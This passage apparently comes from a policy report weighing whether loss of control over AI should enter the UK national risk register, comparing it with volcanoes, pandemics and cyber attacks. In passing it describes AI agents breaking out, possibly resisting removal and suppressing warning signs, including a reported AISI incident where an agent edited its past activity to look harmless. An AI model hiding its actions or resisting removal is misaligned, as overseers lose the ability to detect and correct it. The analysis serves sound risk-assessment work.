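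| Disease X | After Covid-19 | 5–25% | Covid-19 and a long record of pandemics |
| Nuclear miscalculation | Probably by 2023 | 1–5% | Possibly near misses and knowledge of the weapons |
| Digital resilience failure | 2026 | 5–25% | The 2024 outage |
| Asteroid impact (US) | National strategy in 2018 | Outside the UK scale | Craters, telescopes and calculated orbits |

### How AI compares

No kind of evidence appears in every row of the table. Loss of control has strong evidence of some kinds and weak evidence of others.

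| What helped earlier hazards | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|
| A historical analogue | Partial: computer viruses have spread out of control |
| A physical model | Weak: tests measure abilities, not the chance of an emergency |
| A near miss | Strong for breaking out, weak for resisting removal |
| A scientific champion | Strong |
| A willing department | Unclear |
| Consequences shared with known emergencies | Strong |

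The best historical analogue is probably malware that spreads by itself. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* said the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks had disrupted an oil company, a law firm, American hospitals and a chocolate factory in Tasmania, and that he was struck by how random the victims were. These programs show that software can cause damage worldwide, far beyond any one target. But they followed fixed instructions, whereas an AI agent might find a new way in after staff had blocked the old one.

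In 2014 the government's chief scientific adviser published a collection of evidence that included *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), which argued that policymakers need to take account of unlikely risks that could cause "the premature extinction of humanity". The collection did not represent government policy. Since then, Dame Angela McLean, the current adviser, has promoted scenarios that include loss of control, and the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI) have written to the prime minister about the danger. Having a champion is evidently not enough to get a hazard into a risk register. Beddington also had a growing role in the assessment itself, and could point to departments that had to deal with the consequences.

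Ownership is harder to compare because the government assigns every risk on the register to a department. The 2010 volcanic emergency helped to decide which departments would own that risk, since the Department for Transport and the Foreign Office led the response. No AI emergency has yet forced such a decision. The science and technology department, DSIT, has its own AI risk register, but that does not show that it wants responsibility for a national emergency in hospitals or power stations.

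Under the fourth test in the Blackett annex, a scenario had to add something to the existing ones, so shared consequences can count for or against a new entry. Software that reinstalls itself during a recovery would probably pass that test. Loss of control would also pass the tests on harm and scale if it disabled dozens of hospitals.

The remaining test excluded "extremely unlikely" scenarios, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether loss of control is one. But under the old rules, a shortage of evidence would have put it on the list of risks under review. If officials still keep such a list, the scenario would fit well there until they can score it.

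### Whether AI belongs on a list of events

Some experts think AI does not belong in a risk register. Stephen Cave, who directed a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, told the House of Lords committee in January 2021 that AI was a general technology, like steam or electricity. He said a committee studying steam engines 200 years ago might have worried about exploding boilers and overlooked the industrialisation of warfare and the growth of cities. He therefore opposed putting AI on a chart next to flooding, and wanted officials to start with bad outcomes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI and other factors made each more likely.

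The government now requires the owners of acute risks to consider how AI might worsen them. This is a good way to deal with AI's effects on jobs, crime and politics, but it is less convincing for a sudden emergency, such as an agent that has to be removed from a network, because people would still need to know how to respond.

Simon Beard, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made a related criticism that the assessment treated risks as external events in the near future and gave much more attention to attacks than to failures that develop within a system. Slow loss of control is a failure of this kind. Cave had warned the same hearing that using AI to automate hospitals or the energy grid could make them "more complex, more opaque and difficult to oversee". Adding an entry for a sudden emergency would do little to address this problem, and none of the precedents in the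 table would help much either.

Both kinds of argument influenced the House of Lords committee. It complained that the classified assessment was too long and kept growing. It wanted officials to organise the assessment around common consequences and add a shorter list of disasters that were extremely serious or needed special plans. Loss of control would have to meet one of those criteria to be included in the shorter list.

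### A hazard that changes and may hide

Unlike the danger from a volcano, the danger from AI depends on what developers build, how well they test it and how much access their customers give it, so an estimate could be out of date within months. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute told the House of Lords committee that the "velocity" of a risk, the speed at which it can go from unlikely to likely, was "a significant blind spot". The committee recommended reassessing fast-changing risks more often than the others, rather than leaving them out.

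AI also belongs in risk registers because governments and developers can make an AI emergency less likely. Nobody can stop Iceland's volcanoes from erupting, so a British entry on them can only help people cope. Walport complained to the House of Lords that officials used the national assessment more for handling emergencies and recovering from them than for preventing them. An entry on AI would be a good opportunity to correct that.

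AI also differs from natural hazards because an agent may act strategically. Small earthquakes can warn scientists that a volcano is about to erupt, but officials who relied on similar warning signs from AI would have to consider that a capable agent might suppress them. In AISI's own incident, an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

Terrorists and hackers also hide their plans, choose weak targets and change their methods when defences improve, and both have been on the register for years. The method for assessing attacks already allows for an opponent that adapts. AI is easier to study in one respect, because AISI can run the same exercise many times, whereas no intelligence service can replay a terrorist plot to see what the plotters would do differently.

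### No physical record

Unlike natural hazards, AI leaves no traces that scientists can date and count. But even a physical record does not always give scientists a reliable estimate. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, who served on the Blackett panel, said in 2010 that extremely unlikely, high-impact risks were "at the limits of science", according to the Foundation for Science and Technology.

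The Blackett review describes one way to estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. Analysts studied an airline's records of "deep landings", in which an aircraft touches down too far along the runway. Most of these are harmless. From how often progressively worse ones occurred, the analysts concluded that a jumbo jet could one day run off the end of a Heathrow runway and onto the M25 motorway. This would probably require something else to go wrong at the same time, such as brake failure on a wet surface. But Heathrow had more than 230,000 landings a year, so even a rare combination had many chances to occur.

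Officials could try something similar with AI if companies had to report near misses. They could count how often agents exceed their instructions, how often those agents reach another organisation's systems, and how long staff take to remove the agents. A few years of reports would give officials a record they now lack. The Government Office for Science has already recommended that the government include near misses when it reviews risks.

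The comparison with runways has limits. Aircraft and brakes change slowly, while companies may replace their AI models several times a year, so reports on old models could soon be a poor guide to new ones. A small incident may also have different causes from a large one. If an agent breaks into a server because it misunderstood a test, officials learn little about whether another agent would resist being removed from one.

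Cyber attacks have no geological record either, and they change almost as quickly as AI, so their inclusion in risk registers shows that registers are not limited to stable, physical hazards. They are a weaker precedent for including loss of control over AI, because criminals and hostile states had carried out a great many cyber attacks before officials had to estimate the chance of a catastrophic one. There is not yet a comparable record of AI agents resisting removal.
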